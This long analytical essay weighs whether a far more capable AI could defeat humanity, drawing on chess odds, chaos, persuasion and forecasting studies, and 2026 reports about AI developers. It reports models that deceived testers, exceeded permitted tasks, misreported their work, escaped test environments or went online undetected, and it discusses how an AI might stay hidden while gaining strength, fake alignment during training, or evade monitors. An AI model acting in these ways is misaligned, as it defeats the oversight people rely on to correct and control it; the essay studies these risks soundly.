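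Suppose the weaker side would win 40 percent of the time under its own rules and 1 percent under its opponent's. If each side is equally likely to set the rules, the weaker side's overall chance is about 20 percent. If the stronger side sets the rules nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

The reply is strongest when the abilities that win the contest also help a side to set its rules. An army that controls the roads and ports may be able to decide where the fighting happens. Stockfish's skill at chess gives it no influence over who plays it or how, but the people who run an engine do have that influence. When Kaufman offered a prize for beating Leela at "queen for knight", he chose very fast games, which favoured the bot.

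If both sides must agree to the rules, the stronger player can refuse a two-game match and the weaker player can refuse a 1,000-game match, so they may not play at all. In disputes over rules, the advantage therefore often belongs to the side that is content if nothing happens. A champion who never plays keeps the title, which is bad for the challenger. But a small country that wants to be left alone has achieved its goal if the larger one can't get it to fight.

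A weaker side can rely on its choice of goal, tools or rules if it chooses before the stronger side can stop it, the choice binds both sides, and the stronger side can't act outside it. It helps to choose the rules first, even though moving first usually hurts. A player who proposes rock-paper-scissors to a chess grandmaster has chosen well, but will lose every time if they then show their hand first.

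The weaker side's choice must be binding, or the stronger side may be able to undo the advantage it gives. In the two-game match discussed earlier, the weaker player wins 38 percent of the time and loses 30 percent. If the stronger player could demand one rematch after losing, and only the rematch then counted, the weaker player would have to win two matches in a row. Her chance of winning would fall to 15 percent, and her chance of losing would rise to 42 percent.

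In the Colonel Blotto game, both sides place their forces secretly and can't move them afterwards. Suppose the stronger side breaks this rule by holding back 10 of its 100 units until it sees where the weaker side has sent its 10. It can then match the weaker side's force on every battlefield, and since it wins ties, it keeps them all, however many the weaker side has added.

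## Whether AI would be to humans as a chess engine is to an amateur

Someone who would lose to the chess engine Stockfish can ask for odds, suggest poker instead or decline to play, but some writers on AI think humans facing a far more capable AI would have no such way out. *If Anyone Builds It* extends the Stockfish example to AIs that steer the real world. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. According to titotal, Miles argued that there is no point in working through the details of the fight, because nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent.

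Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The AI wants an outcome that humans don't want.
2. The AI is far stronger than humans, even when humans use all their tools.
3. The world rewards that strength decisively, so the stronger side nearly always wins.
4. Humans have no advantage in resources large enough to make up for the gap.
5. Humans can't change the goals, tools or rules in their own favour.

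The conclusion is that humans lose, though nobody can say how.

An amateur's ordinary game against Stockfish meets all of these conditions. Outside chess, each one needs its own argument. The third and fourth are mainly claims about how the world works, and there is some evidence on both.

### Does intelligence help with long-range plans?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman dispute the third premise. They accept that a future AI may perform far better than any human in many fields, but doubt that it could use that advantage to outmanoeuvre humanity, because they think extra intelligence helps little with long-range strategy.

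They divide goals by how soon anyone can judge the result. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal because engineers can test the design before anybody builds it. Raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal because nobody can be confident that a strategy works until the company has followed it. Taking over the world would also be a long-term goal.

Barak and Edelman's main argument is that forecasts of a complicated system get worse the further ahead they extend, until the best model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Beyond that point, a cleverer forecaster has no advantage, so they think a strategy that depends on a long chain of moves and replies, like a queen sacrifice in chess, would rarely work in business or politics. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have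 little advantage, if any. Similarly, they think humans with short-term AI tools could compete successfully against an AI with long-term plans.

As evidence, they give the average scores of Swedish men in the army's entrance tests of cognitive ability.

| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 |
| Economists | 7.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 |
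| Members of parliament | 6.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 |

A score of 6.7 is about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, or higher than roughly 80 percent of men. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent.

This is weak evidence. The heads of large companies scored well above the heads of small ones, and almost as high as lawyers and judges. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds that companies may have to give up some intelligence to get other qualities, such as charisma. If so, intelligence could matter a great deal without deciding who gets the job. The scores also compare people only with other people, so they can't show what a mind far outside the human range could do.

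AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence helps less where events are hard to predict, but points out that finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult. On this view, the gap between humans and a very capable AI may be smaller than people expect, but Barak and Edelman haven't shown that it is close to zero.

One reader of the essay objected that an AI would need only one of its long-range plans to work. If it had ten independent plans, each with a 5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 40 percent of the time. But this assumes the AI can try all ten, and a failed attempt might warn people about the rest.

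Barak and Edelman also expected AI to have trouble learning to make long plans. Suppose a program gets a reward only when it reaches the end of a task, and each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete a 20-step task in 36 percent of its attempts, but a 200-step task only about once in 28,500 attempts. A chess program can make up for this by playing millions of games and going back to any position, but the real world can't be reset.

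### What chaos makes unpredictable

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so even an extremely good forecaster soon lacks the information to predict what the system will do. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses this to show that some tasks have a limit on performance that no amount of intelligence can raise. In its standard example, the weather, a detailed simulation does worse after about ten days than looking up the usual weather for that place and time of year.

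Heninger (2023) calculates that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table. After 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times, so an uncertainty that began at the size of an atom is now as large as a disk. A player who measured the ball's position a million times more precisely could predict only eight or nine more bounces.

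Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Past records show how often it rains in Paris, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the averages also change chaotically, which can make them unpredictable too.

Human brains may be partly chaotic, which would make people harder to manipulate. According to an AI Impacts page, chaos in networks of neurons typically makes detailed predictions fail in less than a second. If so, an AI couldn't copy someone's brain, try thousands of sentences on the copy and pick the one that works. The page's author suspects the limit on persuasion is fairly low, but hadn't checked this even against the history of brainwashing.

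### Steering without a long forecast

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that this kind of argument would also rule out human success, yet humans build companies and win wars in the same chaotic world. Showing that an AI couldn't do much better would require showing that people have already found nearly all the order there is to find.

The post also argues that we can control some things that we can't predict. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) can swing chaotically, but it will stand upright and stay there if its support vibrates fast enough. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* says that the more someone can control outcomes, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. Another commenter, on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, expects a capable AI to choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

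These replies are right about plans that can change along the way, like the friend's drive to the airport. If a pinball player could nudge the ball after every second bounce, they would only need to predict the next two bounces, however long the game lasted.

Chaos rules out one exotic kind of takeover. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with the AI in control. No intelligence could plan that chain from the start. An AI that checked the result of each action before choosing the next would avoid this problem. But humans can correct course too, so a lot depends on which side notices and reacts to changes first.

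The need to run experiments could slow down the cleverer side. *Understanding AI's The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that the two think nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. Yet they also guess that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. The reviewer thinks living things, wars and elections are too complicated to work out by thought alone, so even a brilliant planner has to try things and wait for the results.

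A character in Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* gives two examples of intelligence replacing experiments. She points out that biologists used to need X-ray experiments to find a protein's shape, whereas the program AlphaFold 3 predicts it from the DNA sequence, and that some viruses designed by an AI model worked on the first try. These are good examples, but AlphaFold's developers trained it on protein structures that other scientists had spent decades measuring. An AI would save less time in a field where nobody had done the experiments yet.

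### AI against expert persuaders

Barak and Edelman doubted that an AI could become extremely good at manipulating people. They compared this to persuading a dog to give up a bone, where being far cleverer than the dog doesn't help much. Since then, researchers have measured how well AI persuades humans.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table compares the changes in agreement with those after a chat about something non-political.

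| Human persuaders | Change produced by the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, had three weeks' notice and could win prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. A conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and one with an AI raised it by 21 pence.

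Much of the AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. With those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

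These results count against the idea that people are too unpredictable for an AI to influence. Giving people many arguments works on average, so the AI didn't need to know how a particular person would respond to a particular sentence.

But these experiments are weak evidence about long-range strategy. Each conversation was short, and nobody argued for the other side. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An AI that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people, and its opponents could use AI to talk to them too. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the AI might do worse against a friend or a trusted doctor.

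### AI wins a forecasting cup

Forecasting is closer to the skill that Barak and Edelman had in mind. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said in February that its professional forecasters still did better than AI models, and projected that AI could pass them by the middle of 2027. On 5 September an AI won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times). The questions covered subjects such as oil prices and the spread of a virus. The winning program's developer says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

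The best human forecasters may not have entered the cup, so it doesn't show that AI beats them. The *Telling the Future* post "Tetlock Among the Machines" (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. It gives more weight to a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found no statistically clear difference between AI and skilled human forecasters on a shared set of questions.

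An older result bears more directly on whether skill still helps when predicting further ahead. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. For questions like these, then, a difference in skill between humans was enough to make forecasts five times as far ahead equally reliable. If skill stops helping beyond some point, ordinary forecasters hadn't reached it at 60 days.

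Nobody has shown that AI can do the same over years. The cup's questions were about events at most four months away, and capable AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked their long-range predictions.

To choose between two plans, a strategist also needs to forecast what would happen under each, which is harder than predicting what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on "if this, then what?" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts at the institute still thought AI was worse than superforecasters at these questions.

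Even a correct answer to such a question can mislead a planner. Suppose a bad economy makes voters throw out the government, and then continues into the following year. A forecaster would be right to say that a bad economy is more likely if the government changes, but that wouldn't mean the new government caused it. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building a civilization, to test whether AI can distinguish what predicts an outcome from what causes it. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and play on to see its effect.

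The same problem limits what AI forecasters can learn from history. Developers can restrict a forecaster to the information available on some past date and compare its forecast with what happened. They can repeat this as often as they like, which partly makes up for being unable to reset the world. But the records show only what followed from the decisions people made, so an AI can't learn from them what different decisions would have led to.

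### How small a lead is enough?

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that an AI would only need to be slightly but consistently better than humans to take control. Its example is a team video game in which every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. A player 12,000 points above the others would have odds of 3^8, or 6,561, to 1.

A chess engine is far better than an amateur. A player with a lead of only 200 Elo points has an expected score of about 75 percent in a single game. Smaller leads become decisive only in a long match. A side that wins 52 percent of rounds has about a 90 percent chance of winning a match of 1,001 rounds. Trade or advertising might work like this. In a conflict decided by two or three big events, the same side would be only slightly more likely to win than to lose.

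### Can enough resources beat any skill?

titotal drew a simple lesson from beating Stockfish at queen odds. Miles's argument would have predicted that he had to lose, because Stockfish was still vastly better at chess. titotal concludes that for any difference in intelligence, some advantage in resources is large enough to overcome it. If people caught a dangerous AI early, it might face the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity and computers.

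He doesn't claim to know how large the advantage would have to be. His queen gave him 30 percent more material, but he thinks 30 percent more people would be far too few, since generals have often beaten much larger armies. He also lists things that would help the more intelligent side in the real world but don't exist in chess, including secrets, new technology and the chance to turn the enemy's allies.

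Readers replied that a clever AI wouldn't start a fight while it was weak. One argued that humans would learn of the fight only after the AI had made sure it would win. On this view, humans' initial resources don't matter, because humans won't know to use them.

This reply assumes that the AI can get stronger without being caught, which is a contest too. Suppose it has to take 20 risky steps, such as obtaining money or computers, and each has a 5 percent chance of giving it away. It will get through all of them unnoticed 36 percent of the time. If the risk is 1 percent per step, it will succeed 82 percent of the time. So a forecaster who relies on this reply needs evidence about how well AIs hide and how well people look for them. Even if people notice the AI, they might fail to stop it.

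There is some evidence that good judgement can produce resources. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical trader could do. Another company, FutureSearch, let its AI bet with $100,000 and gained 6 percent in about three months.

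Understanding AI gives a historical reason to doubt that intelligence leads to power. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but less brilliant political leaders stayed in charge because governments controlled the factories and armies needed to use the scientists' ideas. The example would be stronger if Fermi or Turing had tried to take over, but they wanted their side to win and had no reason to fight its leaders for control. The Spanish conquests suggest that intelligence can lead to power, since Cortés made up for his tiny force by recruiting the Aztecs' enemies.

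The reviewer also says that because chess players start with equal resources, even a small difference in intelligence can be decisive. This isn't true of a single game between people, where a slightly weaker player still has a good chance. But the reviewer is right that a game with equal starting resources is a poor model of an AI that starts with almost nothing.

Hidden information is harder to assess. The reviewer thinks it makes the world less like chess and limits what a clever planner can do, while titotal thinks secrets help the cleverer side. Both can be true. A general who doesn't know where the enemy is will make mistakes, however intelligent he is. But if one side is much better at finding out the other's secrets and keeping its own, hidden information gives it an advantage it couldn't have in chess.

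Since titotal wrote, Leela's odds bots have learned to play far better without a queen than Stockfish did against him. So an advantage in resources that is large enough against one AI may be too small against another that has had more practice at being outnumbered. But those bots learned by playing with the same handicap over and over. An AI could rehearse parts of a takeover, such as persuading people or breaking into computers, but it couldn't practise the whole takeover repeatedly.

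### There is no Elo rating for the world

In chess, we can say what a queen is worth because we know how players score with and without one. To do the same for humans and AI, we would need to know how far apart they are in the contest as a whole.

*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is mostly about whether such comparisons make sense. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, gives himself a 40 percent chance against a visiting international master called Assi. He thinks no single number can describe a player, because everyone is better at some things and worse at others. A young woman named Tessa tells him that a 40 percent chance would require a rating of about 2330, which he doesn't have. He loses the game and isn't persuaded.

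Tessa explains well why ratings work. If we compared two players' moves in every position likely to come up in their games, the better player might have the better move in 90 percent of them, even though nobody has a number in their head that produces their moves. Because these small differences mostly favor the same player, someone who beats Neumann, the town's best player, will probably beat Humman too. Tessa makes the same argument about intelligence. Humans have many different abilities, but they are clearly more intelligent than squirrels, and an AI could be more intelligent than humans in the same general way.

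This is a strong reply to anyone who says that abilities are too varied to compare. It doesn't show how large the gap is, or how often the more intelligent side would win. Assi himself tells Humman that the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth", and that Humman could teach him many things outside chess. Some readers complained that Humman is so foolish that defeating his arguments proves little, though another thought that experts at AI companies reason much as he does.

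Tessa's method depends on knowing which positions are likely to come up. Chess players can learn this from millions of recorded games. Even so, an opponent can sometimes steer the game towards positions where the stronger side plays badly, as the attackers did with KataGo. There is no record of conflicts between humanity and a superhuman AI, so nobody knows which abilities would matter most in one.

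Tests of separate skills, however good, can't measure an AI's overall lead over humans in a conflict. If an AI beat humans in 60 percent of forecasting contests and 90 percent of persuasion contests, the Elo formula would put it about 70 points ahead at forecasting and 380 points ahead at persuasion. Its overall lead could be close to either number, or outside that range if the conflict depended on something else, such as who controlled the power stations.

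A strategy game would allow a better measurement than separate tests. Researchers could have humans and AIs play Freeciv thousands of times, give one side more cities at the start, and find out how many cities make up for a given difference in skill. This would produce ratings for a contest with hidden information and unequal resources, but they would apply only to Freeciv, where the programmers have already decided what each side can do.

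## Who chooses the goals, tools and rules when the opponent is an AI

Before anyone plays a strategy game, its programmers decide what each side can do. People make many of these decisions about a real AI, because developers train it, customers can use it too, and someone has to pay for its electricity. An amateur who could train Stockfish to lose, borrow a second copy of it or switch off its computer would have much less reason to expect defeat.

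The argument that humans would lose assumes that none of this helps them. Events in 2026 are relevant to its premises about the AI's goals, humans' tools and the rules.

### Would there be a contest at all?

A much stronger AI is no threat to people if its goals match theirs. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the usual argument that advanced AI will destroy humanity, several of them about goals.

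Grace points out that a system can work towards a goal without pursuing it by every possible means. A thermostat only switches the heating on and off. A far more capable system could keep the room at the same temperature by rebuilding the house, paying for research and founding a mining empire. Useful systems could fall between these extremes, tidying a house or running a social media account without ever looking for ways to gain power. She expects customers to prefer these, just as employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

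An AI's values also don't have to match human values exactly. Humans disagree with each other, so there must be a range of values that most people could live with. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that an AI whose goals left out boredom, for instance, might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace replies that programs that learn from examples rarely make such omissions. An image generator trained on photographs, for example, almost never leaves the nose off a face.

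Goals can be short-term too. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game won't spend that time raising money for chess lessons. Likewise, an AI whose goal is to finish a report this afternoon has little reason to take over the world.

Barak and Edelman think training will tend to produce short-term goals. Suppose developers reward an AI programmer whenever its code passes a test, and later let it write the tests as well. It could write one faulty test, accept a low reward now and collect high rewards from then on. They don't expect this, because the training rewarded each task separately. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict the next word in human-written text. After ten repetitions of "blah", another "blah" is easy to predict, so a model maximizing its total score would fill the page with them, but GPT-3 didn't.

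The example was more reassuring in 2022, when reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for results) had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. OpenAI now uses it on its most capable models and builds agents for long tasks. If the reward depends on the result of a whole project, training no longer favors treating each step separately.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a prominent defender of the view that developers can give an AI the goals they intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Anthropic trains its models with a written "constitution"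 of values and principles (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### When training goes wrong

Grace describes two ways training could produce the wrong goals. First, a model sees only a limited number of examples, so what it learns may differ slightly from what its developers meant. More examples would reduce this error. Second, a model may understand that it is in training and pretend to share its developers' goals until it is free to pursue its own, which could be almost anything. Grace thinks the remaining error may be very small if developers can avoid creating a model like that.

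People disagree about how likely such a model is. Amodei has criticized what he calls a hidden assumption, that a powerful AI would be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". A commenter in the discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that this is a conclusion people have argued for carefully. If so, a defender of training has to find the mistake in their argument, not just point out that today's models don't behave this way.

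OpenAI's tests of one model show that training can have unwanted effects. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its permitted tasks without checking back. In some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was, however, less likely than before to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is still difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

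This is evidence that developers don't always get the goals they choose. OpenAI wanted a model that was both persistent and obedient, and the new version was more persistent but less obedient. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would want an outcome humans don't want, because in the reported tests the model seems to have carried its users' own tasks too far. That can cause users serious problems even if the model has no goal opposed to theirs.

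Other evidence is more favourable. The tests found the problem before the public had the model, and OpenAI chose not to release it. The earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, had been less deceptive. The system card that OpenAI (2026) published with it, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes tests of whether the model behaves as intended. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks.

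A good test result is more reassuring if a model with unintended goals would be unlikely to pass. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has unintended goals, and that a model with the intended goals passes the tests 95 percent of the time. If a model with unintended goals would behave well during testing and pass 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the developer's estimate only from 10 percent to 9.5 percent. If it would pass just 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate to 1.2 percent.

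Developers could estimate this pass rate by deliberately training some models to have a bad goal and checking whether testers who don't know the goal can find it. If the testers nearly always succeeded, even with very capable models, the first premise would look much weaker. If they usually failed, good results in a system card would be weak evidence about a model's goals.

Even a reliable training method has to work many times. If each powerful model has a 2 percent chance of ending up with dangerous goals, and the chances are independent, at least one of 50 models will have them 64 percent of the time. But that model would still have to deal with the other 49, and Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against badly built ones.

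### Humans with AI on their side

Barak and Edelman think humans will have AI on their side in a fight against AI, so the usual picture of humans against AI gets the sides wrong. They think people could lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were the only powerful AIs in several important fields. Otherwise, people could get similar abilities from tools whose goals end with each task.

Barak and Edelman give two reasons to think such tools will be available. First, developers may be able to take useful parts out of a long-term system, much as Stockfish's developers borrowed ideas from AlphaZero. Second, checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, even though it took scientists thousands of years to discover. A very capable AI might therefore explain a plan to people who could never have thought of it. Barak and Edelman also hope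 that AI tools will help programmers write far more software that is mathematically proven secure, which would protect people from human attackers as well.

Grace makes a similar point about art. An AI that makes pictures by itself would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist using an image generator in late 2022.

Grace also thinks people overestimate what one clever mind can do. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from knowledge and equipment that millions of other people produced. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. So an AI that is somewhat cleverer than any human could still be much weaker than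 human society. This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by a single, slightly superhuman AI. It is less convincing if many AIs work together, and Grace herself guesses that AIs will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

Some results from 2026 are what Barak and Edelman would have predicted. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Claude Mythos 5 designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight kinds of calculation. The model proposed a design, received a score from an automatic evaluator and tried again, with no human help between rounds. Some of its circuits were at least ten times better than published ones. Designing these circuits is a short-term task in Barak and Edelman's sense, because anyone can grade the result. People can also use the circuits without trusting the AI that designed them.

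But the humans' tools may be weaker than the opponent. Barak and Edelman write in a footnote that teams of humans and engines used to beat engines playing alone, but that nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared. They presume that the humans would now add nothing. If so, the result would depend on whose engine is better, and humans would need tools close to the level of the AI they face.

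Humans would also need to use their AI tools quickly enough. Grace lists some advantages that an AI acting on its own might have over a person with equally good tools. There may be no tool that does what the AI can do, the AI can keep the final goal in mind at every step, and it doesn't lose time moving between its own thoughts and a separate program. The lost time hardly matters in a big, slow decision like choosing a mortgage, but getting out a calculator would take too long in a mental arithmetic contest. Humans with AI tools might therefore keep up in scientific research but fall behind in a conflict where each side has seconds to respond. In the persuasion experiments, too, much of the AI's lead over expert debaters came from its speed.

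People may also be unable to trust their tools, whereas the chess cheats in Keren's experiment knew that the engine was helping them. If dishonest advice would lose a person as much as honest advice would gain them, following the advice is worthwhile when it is more likely to be honest than not. If dishonest advice would lose them 50 times as much as honest advice would gain them, they should follow it only when the chance that it is honest is above 98 percent.

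Grace argues that if people can't tell what an AI's values are, they have a reason to give important jobs to someone else, even if the AI would do them slightly better. Withholding those jobs makes it harder for AIs to gain power, but it also deprives people of the help that Barak and Edelman are counting on. Checking the AI's work avoids this dilemma only where checking is easy, as it was with the quantum circuits but isn't with long-range strategies.

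Companies may not want to stop at short-term tools. OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to do more complex work with less human help. At the end of September it added a section to the GPT-6 Astra system card about "dots", always-on agents that it says can "handle everything". These products show that OpenAI expects customers to want long-term AI, but not that long-term AI is better. If it turns out to be much better, companies that stick to short-term tools will lose business, and Barak and Edelman's argument will fail by its own standard.

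To test who is right, researchers could give the same projects, ranging in length from a day to a year, to an AI working alone and to people using tools of the same generation. Barak and Edelman would expect the AI's lead to shrink or disappear on the longer projects. If it grew instead, the premise that AI is far stronger than humans with their tools would become more plausible. The longest projects would be the most informative, but the models would be out of date by the time those projects ended.

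### The limits that people set

People also decide what an AI can reach and whether it runs at all. Grace points out that a person's power depends heavily on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them and give them legal rights. An AI doesn't automatically get any of these, and its owners can keep the money its work earns. Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee control over others. Grace gives the example that elephants haven't in any sense defeated gnats.

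Developers used some of this power in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model after a security incident in July. In October, OpenAI began training its most capable models without internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, partly to prevent theft.

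In chess, an illegal move doesn't count, and the arbiter makes the player take it back. But a limit on an AI works only if something stops the AI from crossing it, and people can't block an action they haven't thought of.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes agents whose possible strategies people can't work out in advance. Whether people can do so depends on the agent and on where it acts. Tic-tac-toe is too simple for a brilliant opponent to surprise us, but a computer playing it is also a physical object in a much more complicated world. Listing the legal moves would not prepare a player for the article's hypothetical program, which uses its own circuits as a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander 20,000 dollars to punch the player.

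Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases where people wouldn't recognize the winning strategy even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century would understand a plan to cool a house by running cold river water over the walls. But if they saw a drawing of an air conditioner, they wouldn't understand how it could cool the house, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. If they wanted to stop an opponent from cooling a house, they wouldn't think of banning air conditioners.

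An AI can surprise people without being cleverer than them overall. It may just explore options that people don't. The program that beat KataGo did this, even though it played ordinary Go like a novice.

In 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set for their tests. Setting a limit therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI will stay within it. Some limits may still hold, and the developers were able to stop the agents and change the limits afterwards.

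OpenAI then used other AI agents to look for weaknesses in its own defences. The agents found problems in almost every service that still gave its models a limited connection to the internet, and the company fixed them. But the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors. This is OpenAI's judgement of its own security, and it applies to the agents the company had at the time.

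People can block many of an AI's possible actions without thinking of each one if they can take away something those actions require. Suppose that an AI's computers have 10,000 connections to the outside world, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a flaw that the AI could use. If the flaws are independent, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one. Cutting the number of connections to 100 lowers the chance to 1 percent, even if nobody knows what the flaws are.

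Limiting the connections is difficult because people want them. After the July incident, OpenAI reduced the number but kept some for measurement, record-keeping and checking users' identities. A company that sells an AI agent has to let the agent reach customers' files and websites so it can do the work they are paying for. The safest limits are therefore harder to keep in commercial products than during training.

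Developers could test whether limits keep up with more capable AIs by asking each new model to break out of defences that held against the previous one. If the defences usually held, that would be some evidence that people can set limits for an AI more capable than the ones they tested. If each new model broke out, a forecaster should expect the next one to do so as well. Even a long run of successful defences wouldn't prove that limits would hold against an AI that knows facts its testers don't, like the physics behind the air conditioner.

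### Refusing to play

Someone who expects to lose to Stockfish can decline to play. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to do the same with superhuman AI by not building it. People can make that choice without having to outwit a cleverer opponent, because the opponent doesn't exist yet.

Developers made some smaller refusals in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused part of its training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. On 20 September an agent in training got online when it was supposed to be offline. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November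 to January, to improve its security and its alignment with human values.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei presents this as a small first step towards preventing AI from building better versions of itself without human guidance.

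All this shows that companies can stop training when they want to, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop for years or give up a profitable product. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released new models in September and November, and that outsiders have only the company's word for the original and new training dates. The author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company also mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Smaller research projects are continuing during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

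Competition is the main obstacle to longer pauses. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, citing what happens when only one developer pauses. In August, OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals follow.

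Suppose two companies are equally close to building a dangerous AI, and the first to finish determines the risk for everyone. The risk of disaster is 20 percent if that company hurries and 5 percent if it takes its time.

| | Company B slows down | Company B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows down | 5% | 20% |
| Company A hurries | 20% | 20% |

Companies A and B would be safer if both slowed down. But if B is going to hurry, A would make nobody safer by slowing down and would give up its chance of finishing first. Each company might therefore hurry while wishing that neither would.

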